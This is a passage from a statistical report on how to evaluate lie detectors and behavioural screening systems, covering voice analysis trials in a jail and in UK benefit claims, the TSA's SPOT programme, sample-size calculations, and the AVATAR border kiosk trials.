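| CVSA, expert | 19% of 36 | 27% of 379 |
| LVA, interviewers | 15% of 67 | 5% of 667 |
| LVA, experts | 4% of 68 | 7% of 668 |

These figures pool the answers about all five drugs. The CVSA expert judged only about half as many answers as the interviewers because many recordings were too distorted to read. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* reports 15% because it averages the interviewers' results for the five drugs, which gives the handful of men who lied about opiates as much weight as the much larger group who lied about cocaine.

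A program that flagged answers at random would have the same percentage in both columns. The experts did slightly worse, flagging honest answers more often than lies. The interviewers flagged lies two or three times as often as honest answers, so their readings may have contained some information. For CVSA, pooling the drugs could explain part of that gap, because the interviewers flagged more answers, honest or not, about cocaine and methamphetamine, and the men also lied more often about those drugs than about opiates or PCP. Damphousse and colleagues looked at each drug separately and concluded that neither program beat chance. LVA's results on opiates and PCP were exceptions, but they depended on very few liars.

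Even on the most favorable interpretation, the interviewers using CVSA missed at least four in five lies. They judged about 83% of answers correctly, but would have judged about 90% correctly if they had called every answer honest.

The urine test was also sometimes wrong. The laboratory used a quick screening test and skipped the confirmatory test, which would have cost over $5,000. A man who had forgotten smoking marijuana counted as a liar. The researchers also classed a man as deceptive if he admitted using a drug but tested negative, although he may have used it too long ago for the test to detect.

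Such mistakes make a good detector look worse than it is, and it is possible to work out by how much. Let *e* be the share of supposed liars who were really honest, *d* the true detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. If the mistakes have nothing to do with what the machine flags, the measured detection rate is

(1 − *e*)*d* + *ef*.

Suppose a program really catches 90% of lies and flags 8.5% of honest answers, the average false alarm rate in this study. For its measured catch rate to be only 15%, *e* would have to be 92%, meaning the urine test was wrong about nearly every man it identified as lying.

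The weak stake is harder to dismiss, because the researchers had promised the men that nothing they said could harm them. Damphousse and colleagues reply that arrestees are wary, and that many had lied in earlier surveys despite similar promises. V-Worldwide, the company behind LVA, complained afterwards that the speakers had "no real accountability". It also objected to the rapid questions and the full-sentence answers. But its own trainer had approved the procedure beforehand, and the company had insisted on the conversational format. The study is good evidence against using either program in interviews like these, but it doesn't show how they would perform with a suspect who could lose his freedom over a lie.

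### Random checks on British benefit claims

The British benefits trial, whose subjects had more to lose, used LVA, one of the two programs from the jail. From August 2008, the Department for Work and Pensions helped pay for local councils to try it on people claiming help with their rent. Ministry of Truth's blog post *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* gives the most detailed account of the results. Its author, who obtained the trial data through a freedom of information request, is scathing about the technology but quotes the government's evaluation at length.

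A council employee asked scripted questions by telephone while the software analysed the claimant's voice, and the process produced a rating of low or high risk. In normal use, low-risk claims would be processed without further checks. High-risk claimants had to send more documents, and could face a second interview or a home visit. During the trial, councils also ran an audit that most organisations leave out, by giving these checks to a random sample of just under 10% of low-risk claimants.

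The checks found problems with 51% of the high-risk claims and about 22% of the low-risk ones. The blog calls the 51% "sensitivity", a common name for the detection rate, but that figure is the share of flags that were right. The detection rate also depends on how many people were in each group.

A rough estimate is possible. Councils checked about 5,600 low-risk claimants. If that was a tenth of the total, they had rated about 56,000 people low risk and overpaid about 12,300 of them. In the second phase of the trial they rated 3,024 people high risk, but had fully investigated only 1,634 when it ended. Staff told the blogger that they had left many of the others alone because these claimants were obviously genuine, including a good number of elderly people on fixed incomes. The answer therefore depends on what full investigations of the other 1,390 would have found.

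| | Unchecked high-risk claims were like the checked ones | Unchecked high-risk claims were all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 11% | 6% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 5% |

The system was somewhat better than chance in one case and barely better in the other. Either way, it passed about nine in ten of the people the councils were overpaying. These figures are rough because the percentages come from the whole trial, while the high-risk counts come only from its second phase.

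The software's defenders could fairly object that an overpayment need not involve a lie. *Detecting Deception* (UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, 2011) attributes only about a third of the money overpaid in benefits to deliberate fraud. A claimant who has honestly misunderstood the rules should sound truthful, so even a perfect lie detector would miss many overpayments. The trial was therefore a harsh test of whether the software could recognise lying, although it fairly tested what the department wanted to buy.

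Results also varied widely between councils. The evaluation, as Ministry of Truth quotes it, lists five strong positive results, ten weak ones and eight with no positive finding. At the best site over 90% of high-risk ratings were right, and at the worst under 15%. The department decided not to use the system partly because of this inconsistency, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011). The company involved argued that the system worked when councils ran it properly. That may be true, but a national scheme would have had to rely on the same kind of councils.

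A separate pilot in a Nottingham job centre shows how little a result means without an audit. Golding (2009), in *Job centres to scrap lie detector tests for benefit claimants*, reports that just 37% of the people the system identified as lying really were. The job centres dropped the system, but that figure alone doesn't show that it failed. The system would have been worthless if 37% of the people it cleared had also been lying, but impressive if only 5% had.

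### Airport officers against random selection

Terrorists are too rare for an airport to test a screening system on them. The TSA therefore had to use other offences as ground truth when it tested SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). SPOT officers watch the security queue and give passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. A passenger with enough points gets a pat-down, a bag search and casual questions. If the score passes a second threshold, or the officers find something like a forged document, they call the police.

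The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, compared SPOT with random screening. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers they had picked at random and 23,265 they had picked for their behaviour. A passenger counted as high-risk if the officers found a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if the police made an arrest. Larry Willis, who managed the research for the department, told Congress that SPOT was nine times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk traveller (*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*, 2011). He said the study appeared to be the most rigorous evaluation of behavioural screening to date.

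About 1 in 750 randomly chosen passengers was high-risk. The rate among passengers whom the officers picked for their behaviour was nine times as high, or 1.2%, so about 99 of every 100 of them were not high-risk even by this broad definition.

The "nine times" figure compares only people whom the officers searched, and most high-risk passengers were never searched, so it is also not a detection rate. If SPOT picks out a share *q* of all passengers and finds high-risk people among them *L* times as often as random selection would, it catches a share *Lq* of all high-risk passengers. A 2013 GAO report gives figures for estimating *q*. Officers made 247,630 referrals in just under five years, or about 51,000 a year, while some 650 million people a year passed through checkpoints at SPOT airports in 2011 and 2012, so there was roughly one referral per 13,000 passengers. With *L* = 9, SPOT would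 catch about 0.07% of high-risk passengers. The two periods differ, and officers did not watch every queue, but the share would still be under 1% if they had referred ten times as many people.

GAO also doubted the ninefold figure. The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, and may have searched them less carefully because they expected to find nothing. Airports volunteered for the study, and 18 of them joined only after the TSA realised it was collecting too little data. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place between July and September, compared with 33% of the SPOT searches, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.

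The arrest figures have a more basic flaw. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour already had enough points to cross the first threshold when the search began, while random passengers had few or none. Both groups needed the same score before officers called the police, so random passengers had to gain many more points during the search. Every random passenger who was arrested had a false document or a prohibited item, whereas most SPOT arrests were for other things, such as an outstanding warrant, drunkenness or suspected illegal entry. The comparison also uses only about seven arrests in the random group, based on the rate Willis gives of 1 arrest per 10,000 travellers.

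The department acknowledged several limitations but considered them minor and the results reliable. Its contractor said it had trained officers to treat both groups identically, and had used the same officers for both so that the checkpoints kept their normal level of security. The department also rejected GAO's advice to limit the programme's funding, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the behavioural signs.

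Careless searching probably does not explain the whole gap. To produce a ninefold difference through carelessness alone, officers would have had to miss eight of every nine forged documents and illegal items that they would normally have found. SPOT may well have picked out people with drugs or false papers more often than chance. It might not pick out someone planning an attack, since a calm attacker might show none of the signs that a nervous traveller with an unpaid fine does.

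Matching the two groups can improve the comparison. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Passengers whom officers had picked for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. When the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes, the difference disappeared. They attributed the original result largely to profiling.

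### Telling detection from deterrence

A machine that detects nothing can still change what people do if they believe it works. Psychologists call this the *bogus pipeline* effect, because subjects think the researchers have a direct line to the truth. The men in the Oklahoma jail often called the voice analysis a lie detector test. Of the 215 who tested positive for at least one drug, only 14% had denied all recent use. In a 2003 survey that asked the same drug questions without the voice software, 40% of 122 users denied it. Both groups knew that a urine test would follow.

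The difference is large, but Damphousse and colleagues did not randomly assign men to be questioned with or without the software. The surveys took place more than two years apart, and the earlier one was longer and conducted in a hallway rather than an office. Denial also fell much more among marijuana users, from 33% to 11%, than among cocaine users, from 52% to 46%. If the software caused the change, it mostly led people to admit less serious drug use, which suggests a weaker effect on people with a lot to lose.

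Deterrence also makes detection harder to measure. If a machine deters nervous people from lying, those who still lie may be unusually confident, and the detection rate may be lower than if everyone who was tempted had lied.

Organisations can easily overstate deterrence. The Independent's *'Lie detectors' will help catch benefit fraudsters* reported that the British voice pilot had saved the London borough of Harrow an estimated £420,000, as ministers announced its extension from seven councils to 22. According to Ministry of Truth, that estimate assumed that 132 people who refused the voice test and 500 low-risk claimants who reported a change in their circumstances would otherwise have cheated. Some probably would have, but others may really have found a job or moved house. The department's own data showed 90 confirmed overpaid claims in Harrow, of which the system had rated only 16 high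 risk.

Eligible people may also drop a claim because they fear a lie detector. A council that counts every withdrawn claim as prevented fraud would wrongly record these as savings. In *Voice Risk Analysis Pilots*, Adams, Oldfield and colleagues examined the views of claimants and potential claimants as part of the government's evaluation.

A *sham* machine can separate deterrence from detection. It looks and sounds like the real one, but its analysis is switched off and it flags people at random. Suppose evaluators randomly assign 3,000 claimants to three equal groups, and 100 people in each would cheat if there were no machine. Staff investigate 100 people per group. Belief in the machine deters 40 of the 100 would-be cheats, and the real machine detects half of the remaining 60.

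| Per 1,000 claimants | No machine | Sham machine | Working machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| False claims caught | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| False claims paid | 90 | 54 | 30 |

Deterrence accounts for the fall from 90 to 54, and detection for the fall from 54 to 30. Without the sham group, the council would credit the software with the whole fall from 90 to 30. Even software that detected nothing would match the sham group's figure of 54 and seem to have cut fraud by 40%.

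Staff must not know which machine they are using, since an interviewer who trusts the software may question people more firmly. All groups should also hear the same script. The British evaluation judged the scripts and staff training a success but did not assess the software separately, so even a clear drop in overpayments could have come from better questions.

Counting admissions instead of confirmed evasions can also mislead evaluators. In an early British pilot of polygraph tests for sex offenders, 70% of those who took the test disclosed information relevant to their supervision, compared with 14% of those who did not take it. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology notes that nobody knows whether some of the disclosures were false. The offenders had also volunteered, and may have been more willing to talk. The Ministry of Justice then made the tests compulsory in two regions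 and used two others for comparison. Offenders facing the polygraph again disclosed more, but without a sham test, evaluators could not tell how much of this depended on the polygraph's readings.

Deterrence may fade as people learn what the machine can do. Someone who lies and gets through has reason to try again and to tell others. The men in the Oklahoma study were interviewed over less than four weeks, too short a time to show whether this happens. Evaluators could keep the sham running for a year and compare returning subjects with newcomers. If only returning subjects start lying more, they have learned from their own experience. If newcomers do too, they have heard from others. Publishing an evaluation that finds the system does not work could also weaken deterrence, because few people would then fear it.

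## Calculating how many cases are needed

Once evaluators can find out who was deceiving, they need enough evaders to support the claim they want to make. Suppose they want to say that a system misses fewer than 5% of evaders. A system that misses exactly 5% catches each evader with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, it catches all *n* evaders with probability 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 0.051 for 58 evaders and 0.048 for 59. A system that misses 5% or more would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in 20. In statistical terms, catching all 59 gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

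To rule out a miss rate of *m* or more, evaluators need

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*).

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *m* the bottom is close to −*m*, so *n* is about 3/*m*. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*. After *n* cases with no misses, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without a particular complication.

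| Miss rate to rule out | Evaders needed, with no misses | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The exact formula is necessary for very small tests. AVATAR caught all four imposters in its test, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%.

The number also depends on the confidence level, so a claim that a system "misses fewer than 5%" means little without it. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, uses 80% for error rates in ordinary use in its certification rules (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2025). At that level, 32 evaders are enough to rule out a 5% miss rate. The University of York's *single event* uses a stricter convention that allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the number to 72.

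The probability that the claim is true also depends on what evaluators knew beforehand, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that it is true. If every similar system has missed a third of evaders, evaluators should be more doubtful after 59 successes in a row than if every similar system has done well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including such knowledge in the calculation. They warn that using the upper limit to be cautious can backfire when people base other decisions on it.

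### When the system misses some evaders

A test with 59 evaders fails if even one gets through. That is harsh on good systems. One with a true miss rate of 2% would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. Evaluators can avoid this by planning a larger test that allows a few misses. If they allow *k*, they need the smallest *n* for which a system with a 5% miss rate would have *k* or fewer misses no more than 5% of the time:

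Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* evaders from *n*.

| Misses allowed | Evaders needed | Highest miss rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 336 | 3.0% |

With 208 evaders and up to five misses, the system with a 2% miss rate would pass about 76% of the time.

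Evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they test 59 evaders, see one miss and carry on to 93, a system with a 5% miss rate gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. Extending the test again would raise it further.

Evaluators need more evaders to estimate a miss rate than to show that it is low. Mansfield and Wayman give a "rule of 30", which they credit to Doddington. Once a test has produced 30 errors, evaluators can say with 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured rate. If the system misses 5% of evaders, the test needs about 600 evaders to produce 30 errors.

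### Why ordinary traffic is seldom enough

If 1 subject in 1,000 is an evader, evaluators have to establish the truth about 59,000 subjects to find 59 evaders on average. To be 95% sure of finding at least 59, they need about 72,000 subjects. At ten minutes per search, even 59,000 searches would take nearly 10,000 hours.

Evaluators can send in covert testers, search risky groups more often, or audit a random sample of the people the system passed.

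Covert testers are the quickest remedy, since 59 testers provide 59 attempts whatever the base rate. Evaluators then have to assume that the testers behave like real evaders and use the same methods. A few testers can be enough to expose a bad system. In covert tests of the US government's health insurance marketplace, GAO applied for subsidised cover in the names of people who did not exist. All four applicants for 2024 got it, according to Axios' *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud* (2025), and Healthcare Dive reported that the marketplace approved 19 of the 20 for 2025. If those 20 had been a random sample of fraudulent applications, they would show with 95% confidence that the marketplace misses more than 78% of such applications. But GAO chose the methods itself, and GAO (2025) describes the tests as illustrative and not generalisable to the people enrolled.

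Searching risky groups more often, or *oversampling*, finds more real evaders. Suppose 100,000 ferry passengers include 100 smugglers, 60 of them among the 5,000 passengers on one route. Staff search everyone on that route and a random one in 20 of the other 95,000. These 9,750 searches should find 62 smugglers, compared with about ten from the same number of random searches.

Most of the 62 come from the risky route, so evaluators have to *reweight* the results. Each smuggler from the risky route counts once, and each of the two from elsewhere counts 20 times. Suppose the system missed three of the 60 on the risky route. If it caught both of the others, the estimated miss rate is 3%. If it missed one of them, the estimate is 23%. With weights *w*, the 62 smugglers carry roughly as much information as

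(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 100² / (60 × 1² + 2 × 20²) ≈ 12

smugglers from a simple random sample. The statisticians behind a US household survey on drug use expect a similar loss of precision from unequal sampling, according to *Sampling Error Report*.

Reweighting works only if evaluators know everyone's chance of being searched and nobody's chance was zero. If staff had searched only the risky route, the evaluators would have had to assume that the system works equally well on the other routes.

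Random audits of unflagged subjects also find real evaders, and they need no guess about who is risky. But they take a lot of work when the system misses few evaders. Suppose the system flags 10,000 of 100,000 subjects, and staff find 90 evaders among them. Its miss rate is below 5% only if it missed four or fewer evaders. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one evader if it missed five, staff would have to audit a share *a* of the unflagged subjects such that (1 − *a*)⁵ = 0.05. That share is 45%, or about 40,600 people.

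This calculation assumes that a search always finds what is there. If searches found only half of the evaders in the audit, staff would have to audit 90% of the unflagged subjects.

### Why 59 testers may not be 59 attempts

Every number so far depends on the attempts being independent. If 59 testers all hide the same fake bomb in the same kind of bag, and the scanner recognises that bag, the evaluators have in effect run one test 59 times and learned almost nothing about whether the scanner would detect a bomb in a laptop.

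Real evaders also come in clusters. According to survey guidelines from the University of Michigan, people in a group tend to be alike because they chose to join it and because they influence one another, so each further member adds less information. Smugglers who work for the same gang or watch the same online video are an example. A system might catch every smuggler in June and miss most of them in July, after one of them finds a method that works and tells the others.

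Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For equal clusters of *c* people it is

1 + (*c* − 1)*r*,

where *r* measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' results) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent attempts. Suppose 60 testers use six tricks, ten testers to a trick, and *r* is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the test is worth about 11 independent attempts.

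Mansfield and Wayman point out that ten attempts by each of 100 people give less certainty than one attempt by each of 1,000. They advise evaluators to recruit as many people as they can before adding attempts per person.

The FIDO Alliance rules for remote face checks require a laboratory to pick 14 different kinds of fake, such as a printed photograph or a paper mask. The laboratory makes one of each kind for 15 people and tries each fake ten times. The system may accept at most 10 of the 150 attempts with any one kind, and at most 84 of the 2,100 attempts overall.

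Suppose a system rejects all 150 attempts with paper masks. If the attempts are independent, its miss rate for such masks is below 2% with 95% confidence. If all ten attempts with the same mask always have the same result, the 150 attempts count as only 15, and the miss rate could be as high as 18%. The laboratory also uses only fakes that take less than a week to prepare, so passing is little evidence of how the system would perform against an expert with more time.

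### The Australian age-check trial

The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certification body, explains in *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) how it chose the sample size for the Australian government's trial of online age checks. It wanted at least 1,067 participants for a margin of error of 3 percentage points, and at least 384 in any subgroup for a margin of 5 points, both at 95% confidence.

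These numbers come from the standard formula for a proportion. A 95% margin of error, *E*, is 1.96 standard errors, as University of Michigan's *Appendix D (Sample Size Determination)* sets out. For a proportion *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*².

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, so planners who don't know *p* use 0.25 for the product. The formula then gives 1,067.1 cases for *E* = 0.03 and 384.2 for *E* = 0.05. Strictly, these should be rounded up to 1,068 and 385, but the trial's numbers are otherwise right.

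The formula printed in the trial's report, *n* = *Z*²/*E*² with *Z* = 1.96, appears to omit *p*(1 − *p*). It would give 4,268 and 1,537 participants, four times the report's calculated figures, so the mistake seems to be in the printed formula and not in the calculation. The report also starts from Australia's population of 26 million, but a city of one million would need practically the same sample.

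The formula assumes a simple random sample, but the school trials drew their roughly 1,250 to 1,300 participants from 11 sites. If results within a site were even slightly correlated (*r* = 0.01), 1,250 participants would give only as much precision as about 590 sampled independently, and the margin of error would grow from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points.

A sample of this size can show how often a system judges ordinary users correctly, but it provides little evidence about determined evaders, because a pupil who sits in front of a camera as asked is not trying to get past it. The relevant sample for evasion is the 350 to 400 "mystery shopper" cases, in which people tried disguises, different lighting and altered inputs. The Age Check Certification Scheme pooled these cases across several vendors. If 400 cases were spread evenly over ten products, each product would have 40, too few to show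 a miss rate below 5% even if it caught every attempt.

Some of the shoppers were adults playing underage users, so their attempts did not test whether a real child can pass as an adult. The trial's ethics committee also ruled out incentives for taking part, so the shoppers had little reason to try hard.

### A plan for a fictional ferry port

Suppose a port wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its new checkpoint misses fewer than 10% of foot passengers carrying smuggled cigarettes. If the evaluators allow three misses, they need 76 independent attempts.

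Customs officers list 60 ways of hiding cigarettes, and the evaluators draw some of them at random. Preparing a method costs £2,000, and each attempt costs £300. Using 76 methods once each would cost £174,800, so the evaluators decide to have five testers try each method. They guess from earlier tests that *r* is 0.2, so the design effect is 1.8 and they need about 137 attempts. They round this up to 28 methods and 140 attempts, which cost £98,000. Three misses in 76 attempts is the same rate as 5.4 in 137, so they allow five misses.

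If the attempts were independent, a checkpoint that misses 2% of smugglers would pass this test about 94% of the time. Clustering lowers that chance somewhat.

The evaluators also pay £15,000 for staff to search 600 randomly chosen passengers whom the checkpoint has cleared, in case the officers left a common smuggling method off their list. If thorough searches find no cigarettes, fewer than about 0.5% of cleared passengers are smuggling them. The whole trial costs £113,000. If 1 passenger in 1,000 smuggles cigarettes, finding 76 smugglers by searching ordinary passengers at £25 each would cost about £1.9 million.

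If five testers get through using five different methods, the port can say with 95% confidence that the checkpoint misses fewer than 10% of attempts by testers using methods from the list. If all five used the same method, the guess about *r* was wrong, and the trial amounts to 28 independent attempts with one miss. The miss rate could then be as high as 16%, so the port cannot claim that it is below 10%, but it knows which method the checkpoint needs to get better at catching.

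## Running the trial: consent, consequences and staff

A field test with enough cases can still reveal little if the subjects have no reason to fear the result or the staff never look at it. AVATAR's developers ran into both problems at the Nogales border crossing. They published their observers' notes as well as their results, so outsiders can see what happened in unusual detail.

### The Nogales trials

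US Customs and Border Protection's SENTRI scheme gives pre-approved travellers a faster lane at the Mexican border. Applicants fill in an online form, and the agency checks them against criminal, customs, immigration and terrorist databases. An officer then interviews those who pass, asking 20 standard questions. Nunamaker and colleagues estimated that an interview took about 20 minutes and that each officer managed eight to ten a day, too few to keep up with demand. They hoped that one officer could eventually supervise four to eight kiosks.

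The team had six weeks to prepare and could afford only one kiosk. To save time, it used only the microphone and left the eye tracker off. The mock-bomb test in the laboratory had relied on gaze and pupils, so the Nogales trials could not have confirmed that result even if the researchers had known who was lying. The software compared the applicant's voice in each answer with their normal voice and flagged answers that were unusual.

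The team's original proposal promised to determine the kiosk's "performance and accuracy", but they postponed this for lack of time and money. According to Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, the researchers hoped for more than 1,000 interviews in the second trial. But the kiosk stood in a working office, where only one officer could use it on any given day, and the team completed 124 interviews, compared with 134 in the first trial.

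Nunamaker and colleagues call the setting a "real-world, real stakes environment". That is true of the interview as a whole, since an applicant who admitted to drug use or a false address could lose the permit. But the kiosk's flags did not affect the permit, so applicants had almost no stake in how they sounded.

### How many applicants would have a clean record

The kiosk flagged more than a third of all answers.

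| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 134 | 124 |
| Answers rated | About 2,100 | 1,577 |
| Average answers per interview | About 16 | About 13 |
| Normal | 66% | 61% |
| Medium risk | 31% | 35% |
| High risk | 3% | 4% |

The report does not give the share of applicants who had no flags, which matters more to an officer with a queue. If the kiosk flags a share *p* of answers and the flags are independent, the chance that an interview with *n* answers contains none is

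(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance of an interview having no flags is 0.66 to the power 16, or 0.13%, in the first trial and 0.61 to the power 13, or 0.16%, in the second. On these assumptions, fewer than one of the 258 interviews would have been free of flags.

The flags were probably not independent, because some people's voices vary more than others' and background noise can affect a whole interview. One interview had 16 flags in 21 answers. If flags were independent, an interview of that length would have about eight on average, and only one in 1,700 would have 16 or more. Clustering also leaves more people with no flags. If the kiosk flagged 20% of answers from half of the applicants and 58% from the other half, nearly 3% of interviews would have no flags.

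Other kinds of dependence make interviews with no flags rarer. If one question confuses nearly everybody, nearly everybody gets a flag. Comparing people with their own normal voice could have a similar effect, because even a calm and honest person gives some answers that are unusual for them. Interviews also varied in length, and a short one is more likely to have no flags. The true number of interviews with no flags is therefore unknown, but most applicants would have none only if the flags were very strongly clustered.

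Ignoring the medium-risk flags would not solve the problem. If 4% of answers are flagged as high-risk and the flags are independent, about 41% of applicants with 13 answers have at least one high-risk flag.

Most of the flagged answers were probably honest, since the agency had already vetted the applicants and officers rejected few of them at interview. If 5% of the answers in the second trial were lies, the kiosk flagged between 36% of the honest ones (if it caught every lie) and 41% (if it caught none).

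Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, told Scientific American that the kiosk was designed only to find unusual answers that an officer might want to probe, not to indicate that someone was lying. An unnecessary follow-up question does an applicant little harm, but a kiosk that suggests five or six per interview may not save the officer much time.

The developers said that comparing people with themselves would keep the kiosk from flagging someone just for being nervous. This works for nerves that last the whole interview, but not for an honest person who is calm when asked about their address and tenses up when a machine asks about illegal drugs.

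They also found no statistically significant difference in flags between American and Mexican citizens, or between interviews in English and Spanish, and concluded that the kiosk was not biased on these measures. But comparing people with themselves tends to give every group a similar share of flags, whether or not the flags are accurate. To rule out bias, the researchers would have needed to know how often the kiosk flagged honest people in each group.

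### What the observers noticed

Scientific American reports Elkins's view that a pause might mean someone was making up an answer. During one interview at Nogales, a woman stood beside the kiosk and quietly helped her husband, whose English was imperfect, and the kiosk recorded his answers as slow. A laboratory test on fluent speakers would not have revealed this innocent reason for a pause.

Many of the other problems were just as ordinary. People began to answer before the microphone was on. The kiosk asked one woman to repeat herself nearly a dozen times, and the interview ended early. A Mexican citizen who was asked about travel to foreign countries didn't know whether to count the United States. Another woman realised she had answered a question wrongly but could not go back to correct it, so the record contained a false answer even though she was trying to be truthful.

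The first version of the kiosk also stopped the interview when someone gave a disqualifying answer. That followed the agency's normal procedure, but the researchers lost the rest of the data on the applicants of most interest. They changed this for the second trial.

The kiosk could not interview everyone. Many applicants in the first trial spoke only Spanish or were children, and some people were too tall or too short for it. An evaluator should count the people a system cannot assess, because staff will still have to deal with them after launch, and someone trying to evade screening might deliberately join them.

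Officers used the kiosk much less than the developers had intended. It stood in one officer's room, and her colleagues seemed reluctant to bring their applicants there. None of the officers had received formal training. They had to tap each flagged answer on the tablet to see the details, sometimes a dozen times per interview, and after a few days some needed reminding how to switch it on. Officers who had learned to watch for other signs of deception tended to disregard voice analysis.

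Some officers interviewed applicants first and sent them to the kiosk afterwards, too late for its flags to guide the questions. Officers also often told applicants how to respond to the machine, which may have been kind but changed the behaviour the kiosk was measuring.

The developers used these observations to improve the instructions, questions and display. They would have learned little of this from campus volunteers. They reasonably concluded that the kiosk could conduct interviews at a border post, but the trials provide no evidence that it could detect deception there.

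### The Bucharest trial

The EU border agency Frontex sponsored the next field test, which ran at Henri Coandă airport in Bucharest from 9 to 13 December 2013. BORDERS (2013), the research centre behind AVATAR, announced that the kiosk would question real passengers after they left their flights. It would speak their language, ask about visas for their country, and send a summary of their behaviour to guards' tablets.

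The team had fixed some of the problems from Nogales. Magnuson reports in *DHS-funded center experiments with virtual border officers* that the new kiosk adjusted its height automatically and could read passports and fingerprints. Elkins told him that the next challenge was to see whether it worked in a place with as many people as an airport.

Published accounts of the trial contain little about the results. The announcement, Magnuson's article and *UA-developed avatar is helping to screen new arrivals at Bucharest airport* (Nunamaker, 2014) all omit the number of passengers and the share the kiosk flagged. According to Nunamaker, the results will shape how the system could be used in future. Border experts, police students and academics also took part, so even a total number of interviews would not show how many subjects were ordinary travellers.

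Elkins later told Peters, in an interview in *Airport security*, that the team could show that AVATAR "works great in one scenario – such as in Bucharest", but he gave no figures. He added that different questions, languages and cultures turn it into "a brand new system" that the team has to adapt. If so, even a good detection rate from Bucharest would be weak evidence of how well AVATAR would work at another airport.

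### What consent does to the stake

Researchers normally have to tell people what a test is for and let them refuse. People with something to hide can then decline, as they could in iBorderCtrl's border pilot. Suppose a port invites 1,000 travellers, 20 of them smugglers, to try a lie detector. If 90% of the honest travellers and 20% of the smugglers agree, 886 people take the test, and only four of them are smugglers. Those four are probably unusually confident, so they may not be typical of the 16 who declined.

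The port could search everyone who refuses, but then people would no longer be free to refuse. Telling people that the result will not count may persuade more of them to take part, but it also removes their stake, as in a silent pilot.

In the first Nogales trial, no applicant refused to talk to a machine or expressed hesitation about it. The developers took this as acceptance. The lack of refusals also avoided the problem of smugglers opting out. But the applicants were asking a favour of the agency whose officer was in the room, and some may have thought refusing would look bad. Observers noted that one woman seemed worried that the kiosk was a lie detector.

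Giving the result real consequences restores participants' stake in it but puts honest people at risk. At iBorderCtrl's laboratory false alarm rate, a live trial on 1,000 honest travellers would wrongly flag about 240 of them. Biometric Update reported that guards would not use the pilot's results to refuse entry. According to The Intercept (2019), the guard's tablet showed a score out of 100, and the system labelled people "medium risk" or "high risk" depending on how many of their answers it judged false. Even if guards do not refuse entry because of such a label, seeing it may lead them to treat the traveller differently without meaning to.

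### Protecting subjects without removing the stake

Evaluators can reduce the harm from a trial in several ways, and some of them preserve more of the stake than others.

| Safeguard | What it does for subjects | Effect on the stake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Stops trials that would do unjustified harm | Depends on the conditions the reviewers set | Reviewers may not know whether the trial can answer its question |
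| Delayed or reversible decisions | Lets staff correct a mistake before it does lasting harm | Small loss if evaders still expect to be caught | Nobody can give back a missed flight |
| Human review | Prevents a refusal based on the machine alone | Small loss if the reviewer can expose evaders | Staff may ignore the machine or trust it too much |
| Compensation | Pays wrongly flagged people for their time | Almost none | Money may not make up for a humiliating search |
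| Debriefing | Tells people afterwards that they were part of a test | None during the trial | Can reveal the method to future subjects |

The most promising approach is to have a flag lead to a check that honest people will pass. If a port searches the bags of flagged travellers, a smuggler could lose the goods and face prosecution, while an honest traveller is delayed by 15 minutes. The search also shows whether the flag was correct. If the port also searches a random sample of unflagged travellers, being searched no longer marks someone as a suspected liar.

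For a second opinion to protect honest people, the reviewer needs a reliable way to check the machine's result. A bag search can find cigarettes, but no search can establish whether a visitor secretly plans to overstay a visa. In that case the reviewer might have only the same doubtful signs as the machine, and a second opinion would offer little protection.

Compensation need not cost much. If a trial with 5,000 honest travellers has a false alarm rate of 10%, paying €20 to each of the 500 people wrongly flagged costs €10,000. The port should pay people it searches at random the same amount, and should not advertise the payment beforehand, in case someone tries to look suspicious to get it.

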